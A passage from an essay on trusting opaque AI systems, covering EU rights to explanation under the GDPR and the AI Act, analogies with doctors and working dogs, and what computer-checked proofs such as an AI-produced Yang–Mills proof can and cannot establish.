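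To rule out discrimination, someone would have to check combinations of features as well as single ones. In Huang and Grote's example, the applicant would have got an interview as a white man, but not if only their race or only their gender had been different. Two such features give three possible changes to check, and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, but applicants would still have to guess which ones to ask. When the fault is a mistyped number, it would be simpler to show people the data the company holds about them.

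EU law gives people some rights of this kind. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data. A complex formula isn't enough, but the court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

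The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human makes the final decision. Under *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a person can ask whoever made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision is based on a listed high-risk system, such as one used for credit scoring or hiring, and significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't require anyone to explain the system's internal workings.

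This right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but a July amendment postponed the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. The amendment doesn't postpone Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their dates. The right therefore depends on a classification that doesn't yet apply, and it is unclear whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

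### Doctors, dogs and double standards

Patients trust doctors even though nobody can inspect a doctor's thinking either, and they overestimate how well they understand their doctors. Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether it is a double standard to demand transparency from machines but not from people. Huang and Grote describe critics who similarly object that a right to explanation demands more openness than companies, public bodies or even scientists now provide.

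The usual reply is that people have other reasons to trust a doctor: she has a track record, can lose her licence, and has the same kind of brain as her patients. These reasons don't all count equally against machines. A network can have a better track record than any doctor, because a hospital can test it on 30,000 old cases in a night, while a doctor may never learn what happened to many of her patients. A network can't lose a licence, but the law can hold the company and the hospital responsible for it.

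Of the reasons to trust a human expert, shared biology is the hardest to replace. It affects how much we can learn from a test. A medical exam covers a tiny part of what a doctor will face, but we can still infer a lot from a pass because we know from long experience which human abilities go together. Someone who can diagnose a rare disease from a scan will also notice that the scan is upside down. A network might not, so we can infer more about untested cases from 300 correct answers by a doctor than from 300 by a network. Asking for more evidence about the network is therefore not a double standard. This justifies testing the network more widely, but it doesn't show that anyone has to understand it.

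Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares opaque systems to working dogs. A handler can't ask a dog for its reasons, but learns what it does well by working with it and remains responsible for what happens. Wood acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. One difference is that a company's update can change an AI system's behavior overnight.

Wood also distinguishes trust in a system's performance from moral trust. A targeting system may hit every enemy vehicle without accounting for nearby civilians, so that record would justify only trust in its performance. Similarly, in medicine, a network might predict very accurately what patients will cost a hospital, but Huang and Grote note that health costs can be a poor measure of health needs. Patients who struggle to get care may cost little because nobody treats them.

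### Proofs that a computer can check

Sometimes people don't need to trust an opaque process because they can check its output, as with a calculator's square root. Mathematicians can similarly check a proof written in a formal language by using a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. It settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics.

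If a proof checker accepts a proof written by an AI, readers can know that the steps are valid without knowing how the AI found the proof or how often it is wrong. They do have to trust the checker, but that is much easier. Its core can be small enough for experts to read, and other people can write a second checker and run the same proof through it. The checker is therefore an unusually good place to end Durán and Formanek's chain of reasons for trusting a system.

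A checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose mathematicians want a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and someone defines a prime as a number divisible only by 1 and itself. This definition includes 1, which mathematicians don't count as a prime. A checker would accept a valid proof about these "primes", but the proof wouldn't establish the intended theorem. In Durán and Formanek's terms, the checker does something like verification, while comparing the statement with its intended meaning is closer to validation. For Yang–Mills theory, validation would mean deciding whether the formal definitions capture what physicists and mathematicians mean by the theory. Only people who know the field can judge that, so outside experts are still needed after a computer has checked every line.

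Knowing that a theorem is true is different from knowing why it is true. A mathematician who knows only that a proof passed the checker can safely use the result in her own work. But she may not know which assumptions it really depends on, or whether the same method could help with the other half of the prize problem, the "mass gap", which was still open in late November.

Theoretical computer scientists are already trying to protect this kind of understanding. The programme committee of STOC, one of their leading conferences, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission to the 2027 conference must therefore include a video of an author explaining the work.

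The video tests the author's understanding but adds little evidence that the theorem is true. Having to explain the work may also show authors how much they don't understand, as happened to people who tried to explain a dermatologist's method. But an author could read a script that a model wrote, whereas questions from a live audience would be much harder to prepare for.
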